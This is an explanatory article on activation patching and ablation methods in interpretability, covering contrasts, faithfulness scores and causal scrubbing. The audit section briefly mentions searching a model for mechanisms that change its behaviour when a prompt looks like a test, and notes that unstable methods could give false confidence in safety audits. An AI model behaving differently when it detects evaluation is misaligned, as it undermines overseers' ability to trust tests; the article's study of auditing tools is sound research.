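# Activation patching with many counterfactual distributions: what it finds, what it can miss and what it costs

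## What does activation patching measure, and why does the contrast matter?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one part's activity with its activity on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Papers also call it interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis or causal tracing. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against "causal tracing" because some authors use it for only one variant.

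Most patching studies examine language models. These models process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Activations are the numbers these parts compute on a particular input. A component is any part whose activations a researcher can replace: a head, an MLP layer, a direction in activation space that represents a feature, or an edge, which carries one part's output to another.

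### Three runs, two directions

The procedure runs the model three times. Zhang and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the first run, the model completes the clean input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris", and the researcher stores all the activations. In the second run, the model completes the corrupted input, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". In the third run, the researcher uses the corrupted input again but replaces one component's activation with its stored clean value. If the model answers "Paris" again, that component carries information the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones are important.

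"Corrupted" is a slightly misleading word, since nothing is wrong with the sentence about the Colosseum, and many papers use "counterfactual input" instead. A contrast is one clean input paired with one corrupted input.

The example restores clean activations in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. In noising, the researcher runs the clean input and inserts activations from the corrupted run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two methods can find different components. Suppose a component works only when two earlier components both carry the right signal (an AND gate). Denoising finds only the last of the three, because restoring one earlier component leaves the other corrupted. Noising finds all three, because corrupting any one breaks the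 output. If either earlier component is enough on its own (an OR gate), denoising finds all three, but noising misses the earlier two because each can make up for the loss of the other. Real models have both arrangements. A later head may depend on an earlier one, and some models have backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the main head.

The size of the change is the patching effect. In the noising direction, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define it in a way that comes down to this:

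S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x)

Here e is the component, x the clean input, x′ the corrupted input and Y the output measure. A common choice for Y is the logit difference, which in the example is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A negative S means the patch damaged the behaviour. Many papers that work in the denoising direction instead report a share, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where 0 means no restoration and 1 means full restoration.

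As Méloux and colleagues note, a component's importance score S varies with the clean input x and with the source of the corrupted input x′, so it is not a fixed property of the component. If a component has the same activation on x and x′, patching replaces that activation with itself and S is exactly zero, however much the component contributes to the output. Patching can therefore detect only components whose activations differ between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This contrast can locate components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss any that represent only that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, although the model may well need both.

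The same fact makes patching precise. Heimersheim and Nanda describe several prompts that could be paired with the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching with an Italian version locates where the model tracks the language. Using "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the part that determines which attribute of the landmark to look up. The model's behaviour on the clean prompt is much the same each time, but patching locates different parts of the model because the contrast has changed.

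### A toy model

A model small enough to work by hand shows how a single contrast can miss a component. Let N and T be two facts about a prompt, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: say, a certain name and a certain time word. Three components read N and T directly, and none reads another. Component A computes 3N, component B computes 2T and component C computes N − T. The output is their sum:

L = 3N + 2T + C, with C = N − T

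On the clean input N = T = 1, so A contributes 3, B contributes 2, C contributes 0, and L = 5. There are two obvious corrupted inputs, one without the name and one without the time word. Patching each component in turn into the clean run gives these effects:

| Contrast | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C | Change in L when the whole input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N set to 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
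| T set to 0 | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The entry for C in the first row comes from a corrupted input with N = 0 and T = 1, on which C computes −1. Inserting −1 into the clean run gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, which is 1 less than 5.

A researcher who ran only the first contrast would conclude that B plays no part, although B supplies two fifths of the clean output. With only the second, they would conclude the same about A, the largest contributor. Both measurements are correct. C has an effect in both contrasts, but with opposite signs. It appears to support the output in the first and suppress it in the second, and the two effects average to zero.

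Changing both N and T from 1 to 0 misses C. C computes 0 − 0, the same value as on the clean input, so patching it has no effect. Patching A has an effect of −3 and patching B has an effect of −2, so both are found. With N = T = 1 as the clean input, no single corrupted input with values of 0 and 1 reveals all three components.

### Noise against swapped tokens

The toy model was built to illustrate the point, so we need evidence from real models to know whether they behave this way. That evidence starts with a dispute about how to corrupt a prompt.

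In an influential 2022 study of how language models recall facts, Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that represent "Eiffel Tower" when it enters the network), then restored clean activations piece by piece. Restoring activations had the most effect in early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They took this to be the site of factual recall, and it guided their choice of which layer to modify when editing a fact.

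Zhang and Nanda repeated the measurement in GPT-2 XL with two kinds of corruption. One was the original noise, at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The other was symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts and patched blocks of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token. The effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with token replacement. The noise peak was two to five times as high across several block sizes, and the gap remained whether they measured probability or logit difference.

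Zhang and Nanda suspect that the peak faded because noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. They found some support for this in a different task, indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues had already analysed by hand in a smaller model, GPT-2 small. The model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The analysis had identified Name Mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads, which largely determine what the Name Movers do. On clean prompts, the Name Movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, whereas a swap kept the usual pattern with the names exchanged. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then repaired the output after a swap but mostly failed to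 after noise.

The Merkel example suggests another possible reason. Swapping one landmark for another keeps the information that the subject is a landmark, while heavy noise may remove that too. Part of the layer-16 peak could therefore reflect real computation that the swap does not disrupt. The factual-recall experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and Zhang and Nanda avoid calling the noise results illusory. Noise also does not always give the more concentrated result. On addition and subtraction in the model GPT-J, swaps produced a concentration up to four times as strong as noise did, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

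In the experiment closest to the toy table, Zhang and Nanda kept the method fixed and changed only which names they replaced. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and left the second "John" alone, patching detected all three Name Movers and none of the S-Inhibition heads. They counted a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Each contrast therefore missed heads that the other found and that were already known to be important. Zhang and Nanda recommend using swaps rather than noise where possible, and trying several choices of token to corrupt.

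### What later work has confirmed

Their experiments covered only text and models of up to six billion parameters. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to models that also read images. As an alternative to noise, they used pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Adding noise to the image highlighted only the last MLP layers, while the matched pairs highlighted the middle ones. The choice of corruption again changed which layers appeared to matter, but in the opposite direction from the text experiments.

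The strength of the noise also matters. Méloux and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the set of components selected as important changed, with the least consistent results near 0.2. The wording of the clean prompt can also change the result. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models store facts, traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. This example covers only one fact, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

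Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) show the effect with two natural contrasts in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, a study of multiple-choice questions. They moved either the letter of the correct answer or its text, then copied the full activation at the end of an option into the option with the same letter. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this restored 0.94 of the clean behaviour when the letter had moved and 0.18 when the text had. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.72 and 0.91, so moving the text gave the higher score instead.

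Changing the contrast does not always change the result. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used Gaussian noise, which in 6 of 10 test cases reduced the model's output to junk such as repeated characters and scraps of code. The paper then repeated its main measurements with neutral words instead of noise, and the structural findings held. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared noisy, black and white images. On questions about spatial relations and location, accuracy after patching differed by only about a point across the three, but on recognition it was 82 per cent with noise and 92 per cent with either plain colour. Where the results agree, they are limited evidence that the choice of contrast doesn't matter, because all three corruptions remove the whole picture and so make nearly the same comparison.

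Later work has also reproduced the original peak, at least in part. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses Gaussian noise and finds the early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token in all four models examined. Switching off the MLPs identifies the same layers, which is evidence against the site being merely a by-product of noise.

Swaps can also fail, though less conspicuously. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies transformers that produce mathematical formulas from data. After a token swap, patching every component at once should have stopped the model from producing the operator under study. For all the operators tested, it mostly did not, because the swapped input still contained enough of the relevant information. Small effects for individual components then mean very little, so it makes sense to patch everything first and check that the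 behaviour goes away.

### Circuits, contrast sets and audits

Patching components one at a time yields a list of candidates. A researcher usually wants to go further and name a circuit: a subset of components and connections that carries out the behaviour. The standard check is to keep the circuit's own activations, patch everything outside it, and see whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

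faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

where each term is the output measure and "empty" stands for the model with every component patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit.

This check also depends on the contrast, as the toy model shows. Suppose someone has run only the contrast that sets N to 0 and proposes the circuit {A, C}. Only B lies outside the circuit, and it has the same value on both inputs, so patching it leaves the output at 5 and faithfulness is a perfect 1. If the same circuit is tested with T set to 0, patching B lowers the output to 3. The full model gives 5 and the empty circuit gives 4, so faithfulness is (3 − 4) / (5 − 4) = −1. Testing a circuit only on the contrast used to find it therefore cannot reveal what that contrast missed. Mueller and colleagues argue that the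 corrupted input largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is not the same as producing the right name in the first place. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the method of corruption may change the circuit recovered, though different circuits need not mean different mechanisms.

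Studies rarely use only one pair of prompts. They generate many pairs of the same kind from a rule, called a contrast family. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which examines how models count letters. In the prompt "The number of a's in apple is", one family changes the word (apple becomes ada), another changes the letter (a becomes p) and a third changes both. Each family defines a distribution of corrupted inputs, from which researchers can draw as many as they need. A study's contrast set consists of all the families it uses and the pairs drawn from each. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow variations for exploring, because these help identify what each component responds to. To confirm a circuit, they suggest wide variations, which should cover everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle.

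The contrast set matters more in an audit than in exploratory research. An audit searches a model for a stated kind of mechanism so that other people can rely on the answer. For example, a developer might want to know whether anything in the model changes its behaviour when the prompt looks like a test. If exploratory work misses a component, a later study can fill the gap, but an audit that misses one may report that the model has no such mechanism. Méloux and colleagues warn that people are proposing interpretability methods for safety auditing, where unstable results could create unjustified confidence in a model.

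A statement such as "we found no such mechanism" should therefore include "under these contrasts" and list the families. The mechanism may respond to something that no pair in the set changes, as B responds to T. It may respond to two things whose changes cancel, as happens with C when N and T both go to 0. Or a contrast may engage the mechanism but the measurement may still miss it, perhaps because the effect is small or a backup head compensates for most of it. The sensitivity of the test is the probability that it detects a mechanism the contrast engages. More pairs from the same family can help with sensitivity, but not with the first problem, because B would still have an effect of exactly zero on any number of pairs that differ only in N.

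## What does an average over many corrupted inputs measure?

A study with several contrast families ends up with many patching effects for each component, and researchers usually average them into one score. Méloux and colleagues treat that average as an estimate of a definite quantity, the expected patching effect:

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], where the pair (x, x′) follows a distribution D

S is the effect of patching component e on one pair. D determines which clean inputs occur, how often, and which corrupted inputs are paired with each. Nobody can run every pair in D, so researchers average over a sample, which introduces some sampling error. Effects on single pairs vary widely around μ(e). When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the edges of GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean.

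When D mixes several families, the expected effect is the average of the families' mean effects, weighted by each family's share of the pairs. In the toy model, let w be the share of pairs that set N to 0, and 1 − w the share that set T to 0. The expected effects are −3w for A, −2(1 − w) for B and 1 − 2w for C. At w = 0.9, they are −2.7, −0.2 and −0.8. At w = 0.1, they are −0.3, −1.8 and +0.8. A outranks B only when w is above 0.4, and C switches from supporting the output to suppressing it when w falls below 0.5.

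No experiment can determine the right w, because it depends on what the researcher wants to know. To learn what matters in ordinary use, a researcher would match the weights to how often names and time words vary in real text. A researcher who draws equally many pairs from each family, perhaps only for convenience, has also chosen weights, in this case equal ones.

The average also depends on the mix of clean inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the known circuit for indirect object identification on two word orders. The circuit consistently scored better when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second. Adding more prompts with the repeated name first would therefore raise the average score without changing the circuit.

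### Effects that cancel

With equal weights, A scores −1.5 and B scores −1, while C's two opposite effects cancel to 0. The zero is correct as a statement about the average output, but it says nothing about whether C matters. Other ways of summarising the same effects give different answers:

| Component | Effects under the two contrasts | Signed mean | Mean absolute effect | Root mean square | Maximum size |
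|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |
| B | 0, −2 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| C | −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The signed mean is the measure for predicting the net change in the output, and only it shows whether a component supports or suppresses the behaviour on balance. The mean absolute effect is the typical size of the change in either direction, in the output's units. By that measure, C matters as much as B. Noise can inflate the mean absolute effect when each effect is itself an estimate, such as a family's average over a few dozen pairs. Errors in both directions count as positive, so a component that does nothing still gets a score above zero.

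The root mean square gives large effects more weight. Its square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so it is above zero for a component whose effects average to zero but differ between contrasts. Noise also inflates it, but a researcher who knows the sampling variance can subtract that variance from the square.

Kousar and Zia (2026) made this correction for image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They replaced each block's output with its average value, then compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from a scrambled perturbation of the same size. In the model DeiT-Small, the two losses differed significantly in seven of twelve layers, with one sign in five layers and the opposite sign in two. The largest difference was 8.75 percentage points, but the average signed difference over all layers was only −0.11 points. The root mean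 square of the differences, corrected for noise, was 91 per cent of the root mean square damage. Differences of opposite sign cancelled across layers here, just as they cancel across contrasts in the toy model.

The maximum suits an audit because it captures the full effect of a mechanism that responds to only one rare contrast, however many other contrasts don't affect it. But a single bad measurement can determine the maximum. It also never falls as researchers add contrasts, so maxima from contrast sets of different sizes are not comparable. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average for circuits too, because the circuit they tested matched the full model on average but not on many individual prompts.

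### Matched pairs and random pairs

D also determines whether the corrupted input depends on the clean one. In a matched pair, the researcher makes the corrupted input by editing the clean input, so the two share everything the edit doesn't change. The researcher can instead draw the corrupted input at random, independently of the clean one. Replacing an activation with its value on such a random input is called resample ablation, although some papers, including Miller et al., also use the term for matched pairs.

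Matched pairs and randomly drawn prompts can give different results however many pairs a study uses. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies small models that write Python code. In one task, the model must work out whether a variable holds a set or a string and continue the line accordingly. Both prompts in a matched pair use the same variable name, but the name varies between pairs. The model also has to copy the name to the end of the line, but the parts that do this carry the same name in both runs, so patching them has no effect on any pair. A randomly drawn prompt would usually have a different name, so patching would reveal the copying. In early experiments for that paper, matched pairs made good scores much easier to obtain but led to circuits that were unsatisfying on inspection.

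Random pairs have their own drawback, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one or one unlike any in its training data. Suppose a model must choose between two labels and relies on one component for the information about which is correct. If that information were only deleted, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead carries the value for the other label, the model gives the correct label a probability of zero and the loss is infinite.

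Matched pairs can also spoof. Miller and colleagues re-examined a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using pairs of athletes from different sports. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, its accuracy was about one third, the same as guessing. With activations from the paired athlete, accuracy was 0 per cent, because the patch supplied a specific wrong sport. A matched pair does reduce conflict between the patched component and the rest of the network, since most of the prompt is the same. Li and Janson think this is the main reason the method is so popular, but they note that some tasks offer no natural way to build such pairs.

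### Averaging the activations instead

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. It needs one patched run for each clean input, where averaging the effects needs one for every pair. The two calculations are

average of the effects: E[Y(x, a(x′))] − Y(x)

effect of the average: Y(x, E[a(x′)]) − Y(x)

where a(x′) is the component's activation on the corrupted input. They agree whenever the output is a linear function of the activation, as in the toy model. C's activation is −1 under one contrast and +1 under the other, which averages to 0, its clean value, so mean ablation also gives C an effect of zero. This time there are no individual effects to go back to, and so no way to calculate a mean absolute effect, a root mean square or a maximum.

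When the output is not linear, the two can differ completely. Suppose the output is a², and a is +1 or −1 equally often in the corrupted data, so the average of a is 0.

| Clean value of a | Clean output | Output with a = 0 | Effect of mean ablation | Average output with a = ±1 | Effect of resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The output depends only on the size of a. In the first row, the clean and corrupted values have the same size, so resampling finds no effect, while mean ablation finds one because it inserts a value that never occurs in the data. In the second row, the sizes differ, but the positive and negative corrupted values average to the clean value, so mean ablation misses the difference. For a square, the gap between the two methods always equals the variance of a, which is 1 here.

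How much this matters in practice depends on how far real networks are from linear. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually varied the activation of key neurons between its values on a true statement and on a matched false one, and measured how much various later parts of the network contributed to the model's verdict. Straight lines fitted at three points predicted the contributions at other points reasonably well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation depending on the model. The response levelled off once the activation went past its value on the opposite statement.

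Mean ablation can easily go past that point. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement on a scale from +1, the clean value, to −1, the value on the partner prompt, with 0 halfway between. Suppose a neuron averages 0.5 over the dataset. If its clean and partner values are 0.9 and 0.1, mean ablation gives 0 on this scale. If they are 1.0 and 0.6, it gives −1.5, which is past a full swap. Mean ablation may therefore be neutral on average without being neutral for any particular pair. Zero ablation and resampling are no better controlled, because their positions on the scale also depend on the data.

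Resampling usually disturbs an activation more than mean ablation does. If an activation varies around its mean with variance σ², replacing it with the mean shifts it by a mean squared distance of σ². Resampling replaces it with an independent draw, which doubles the mean squared distance to 2σ², or about 1.4 times as far in root mean square. Replacing it with an average over n random inputs gives σ²(1 + 1/n), which matches resampling at n = 1 and approaches mean ablation as n grows. Kousar and Zia compared the two methods on the twelve blocks of a vision model and found that they ranked the blocks by damage almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none, which is consistent with the larger shift.

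### Zero and optimal ablation

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It needs no dataset, but as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. It also removes any part of the activation that is the same on every input in the dataset, which mean ablation and resampling leave in place.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with itself, so the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys it and the program fails. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling against a reference circuit based on zero ablation, and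 none recovered it fully. The mismatch came from whether reading positions counted as part of the task. When Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuit as the edges needed under resampling and had all three algorithms patch edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that least damages the model's predictions on the task. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and their average damage is at least that of the best constant. Li and Janson argue that any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing, since the best constant also reveals nothing about the input.

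They compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, ablating each of its 156 attention heads and MLP layers in turn. Damage here is the divergence between the model's predictions before and after:

| Method | Replacement | Average damage | Rank correlation with matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | average over the task's prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
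| Resample | value on a random prompt from the task | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | least damaging constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Matched pairs | value on the same sentence with other names | 0.0296 | 1 |

By definition, optimal ablation does no more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation, so its low damage is not evidence in its favour. The correlation is more informative, but only to someone who already trusts matched pairs. Even so, the gap is large. For the median component, optimal ablation did less than a fifth of the damage that resampling did, so on Li and Janson's account, most of the damage from resampling in this task comes from wrong information.

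The method has drawbacks. Finding the constant takes training. The version that Mueller and colleagues use starts from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each component. The tuned constant might preserve the output by activating a mechanism the model does not normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but doubt that models contain many such dormant mechanisms. A component whose activation never varies across the task's inputs always scores zero, since the best constant is the value it already has.

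### Resampling or the mean?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, a test that resamples activations throughout a network. It gave three arguments for preferring resampling to zero or mean ablation:

- Zero and mean ablation push the network into unfamiliar states in an unprincipled way. The average of several realistic activations need not be realistic, as with a = 0 in the example of the square.
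- Their effect on measured performance is unpredictable. Suppose that fixing an irrelevant module at its mean happens to raise a model's numerical predictions. The module will look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and harmful where it guesses too low.
- They remove variation that the model may depend on. A module fixed at one value acts as a constant, which is a poor guide to what it normally contributes.

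*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses mean ablation to test circuits and answers each point. Unfamiliar states matter only if the circuit still depends on the parts outside it, and then they should hurt more often than help, so the circuit will tend to look worse than it is. Unpredictable effects add noise but are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. To guard against missing variation that the model needs, the paper also ablates the circuit itself and confirms that performance collapses. It concedes that mean ablation is a weaker test than resampling, which was much harder for its circuits to pass in early results.

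However, mean ablation is not always weaker. In the example of the square, with a clean value of 1, the component passes under resampling but fails under mean ablation. Resampling also creates unfamiliar states. Li and Janson observe that one neuron's value can usually be almost predicted from the others in its layer, so changing it alone nearly always creates a combination the model has never produced.

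Ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to low-resource languages, a comparison set of heads outperformed the proposed circuit on several languages when everything else was zero-ablated. But removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the comparison set's high score may reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that had been interfering. This result supports testing a circuit both by removing everything else and by removing the circuit itself, whatever values replace the ablated activations.

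### How far faithfulness scores moved

By 2024 researchers had published circuits for several tasks, each with a faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven such studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored some of the circuits with the methods swapped.

Their main case was the circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had originally reported that it preserved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, using mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. Each change to the procedure moved the score:

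- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. At the specified positions the median was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This was the version that best matched the original hypothesis.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
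- Ablating at every token position lowered the score.
- Using more prompts to compute the mean raised it steadily. That fits the σ²(1 + 1/n) formula, since an average over fewer prompts moves activations further.

The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 85 per cent. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average 288. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and got much higher scores, with some individual prompts in the tens of thousands of per cent. Dividing the averages remains in use, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which combines it with mean ablation.

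Miller and colleagues concluded that the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because the ablation partly determines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the parts that lead the model to predict a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to study how it picks the right name.

The problem has persisted beyond those experiments, which used small models and circuits mostly found by hand. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used matched pairs to test circuits for completing code documentation, then repeated the test with mean ablation. With mean ablation, accuracy was 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the ablation method grows with the number of edges ablated, so the smallest and most readable circuits may be the most sensitive.

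The choice also affects which circuit researchers find. Méloux and colleagues ran the same search twice in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, once with mean activations and once with activations from matched pairs. They measured the circuits' overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.96 for a task on subject-verb agreement, but only 0.57 for a task that asks for a year later than a given year. When they also combined the scores by median instead of sum, the overlap on the year task fell to 0.09. All three circuits for that task had nearly the same error rate, so comparing error rates would not have revealed that the circuits differed.

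Other results have held up when the replacement changed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined heads that let a model learn from examples to add one to every sum. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement tailored to each prompt all cut accuracy on that task to 0 per cent and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100 per cent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared methods for finding backup heads in GPT-2 small. It scored how well each method ranked the heads, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Ablating heads one at a time scored from 0.60 with zero ablation to 0.75 with mean ablation. A method that ablates heads in combination scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement tried, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the replacement came from testing heads one at a time.

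Some recent studies include this check in their design. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses the same selected heads throughout and measures their effect under removal and under patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit will be right for all three interventions.

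## How does causal scrubbing resample activations?

In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis under test determines which inputs supply the replacement activations, whereas in the experiments described so far the researcher chooses them directly. The researcher writes down what each part of the network is supposed to compute. An algorithm then works out which replacements should be harmless if that is true, and makes them all in the same run. If the explanation is right and complete, the network should perform as well as before. Chan and colleagues introduced the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

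### Writing down a hypothesis

A hypothesis has three parts:

- The model graph divides the network's computation into nodes, such as attention heads, with arrows showing which node feeds which. It can include the calculation of the loss, so that the final output is a single number.
- The interpretation graph is a simpler computation on the same inputs, made of steps a person can understand.
- A map links each node of the interpretation to the node of the model that is supposed to do the same job. According to the hypothesis, anything in the model without a counterpart is unimportant.

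Redwood Research explains the method with a model that reads three numbers and answers true or false. Components A, B and C each read all three numbers, and D combines their results into the answer. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of them is, and C and the third number don't affect the answer.

This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. One is between activations that should be equivalent. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A should compute the same result because 5 and 8 are both above 3, so A's activation on either input can replace its activation on the other. D's activations can also be swapped, since each input has at least one number above 3 in the first two places. B's can't, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. A's two activations may look quite different, since the hypothesis implies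 only that the difference doesn't affect the answer.

The other kind of swap replaces anything unimportant with its value on any input. That covers C's activation and the second and third numbers as A reads them.

### Working backwards from the output

The algorithm starts at the output and moves towards the input, drawing new inputs from the dataset as it goes. For the reference input (5, 6, 7), whose correct answer is "true", one pass might run like this:

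1. For D, draw an input that has at least one number above 3 in the first two places, say (8, 0, 4).
2. A and B must now match (8, 0, 4), not the reference input. For A, draw an input whose first number is above 3, say (4, 1, 9). For B, draw one whose second number is 3 or less, say (2, 3, 8).
3. For C, draw any input, say (0, 9, 2).
4. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from a random input, say (9, 2, 8). A runs on (4, 2, 8).
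5. Only the second number should matter to B, so keep the 3 and take the others from another random input, say (1, 8, 9). B runs on (1, 3, 9).
6. Run D on these activations of A, B and C, and compare its answer with "true", the correct answer for the reference input.

The original inputs 5, 6 and 7 have all been replaced. If the hypothesis is right, A and B both detected a number above 3 in the original run and only A does now, but the output is still "true". If A instead checks for numbers above 4, the output will be "false", because A received a 4. If C affects the output, contrary to the hypothesis, its random input will change some answers. The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss.

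In patching terms, each reference input is a clean input, and the inputs drawn for it are its corrupted inputs. The hypothesis determines which corrupted inputs can be paired with each clean input. A more detailed hypothesis usually permits more swaps, because each new claim about what a component ignores lets the algorithm replace something else.

### Unfolding the network into a tree

In the example, A, B and C each feed only D. Components in real networks usually feed many others, and the hypothesis may give a component a different role on each path. Suppose X feeds Y and Z, Y also feeds Z, and both Y and Z feed the output. Information from X can then reach the output through Y, through Z, or through Y and then Z. If we patch whole components, the output can combine information from at most two inputs, because only Y and Z feed it directly. Patching both Y and Z also stops X from affecting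 the output.

Causal scrubbing avoids this limit by giving each path its own copy of the components on it. The graph becomes a tree, with a separate input at the end of every branch. When all the branches get the same input, the tree computes exactly what the network does. Giving them different inputs lets three inputs mix where only two could before. Replacing an activation is the same as changing the inputs to every branch that leads into it. The number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, which makes the test slow when the graph is densely connected.

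For each node, causal scrubbing draws a new random input and uses it for all the unimportant parts that feed that node. These parts therefore keep their usual relationships with each other. Drawing a separate input for each part would break those relationships and so test a slightly stronger hypothesis.

Researchers can also rewrite the model before testing it, provided the output stays the same on every input. For example, they can write the output of an MLP layer as f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x)), where f is their own formula for what the layer computes. They can then resample the second term to test the hypothesis that only f(x) matters. This extends the method from whole components to directions, subspaces and approximate formulas.

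### Maximum entropy

Redwood Research describes the resulting distribution of inputs over the branches as having maximum entropy under the constraints that the hypothesis sets. Entropy measures how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. The constraints are that each node of the interpretation receives the same combinations of values, with the same frequencies, as it does on the dataset. According to the theorem, no distribution that meets these constraints has higher entropy than the one causal scrubbing produces, and if the number of possible inputs is finite, no other has equal entropy.

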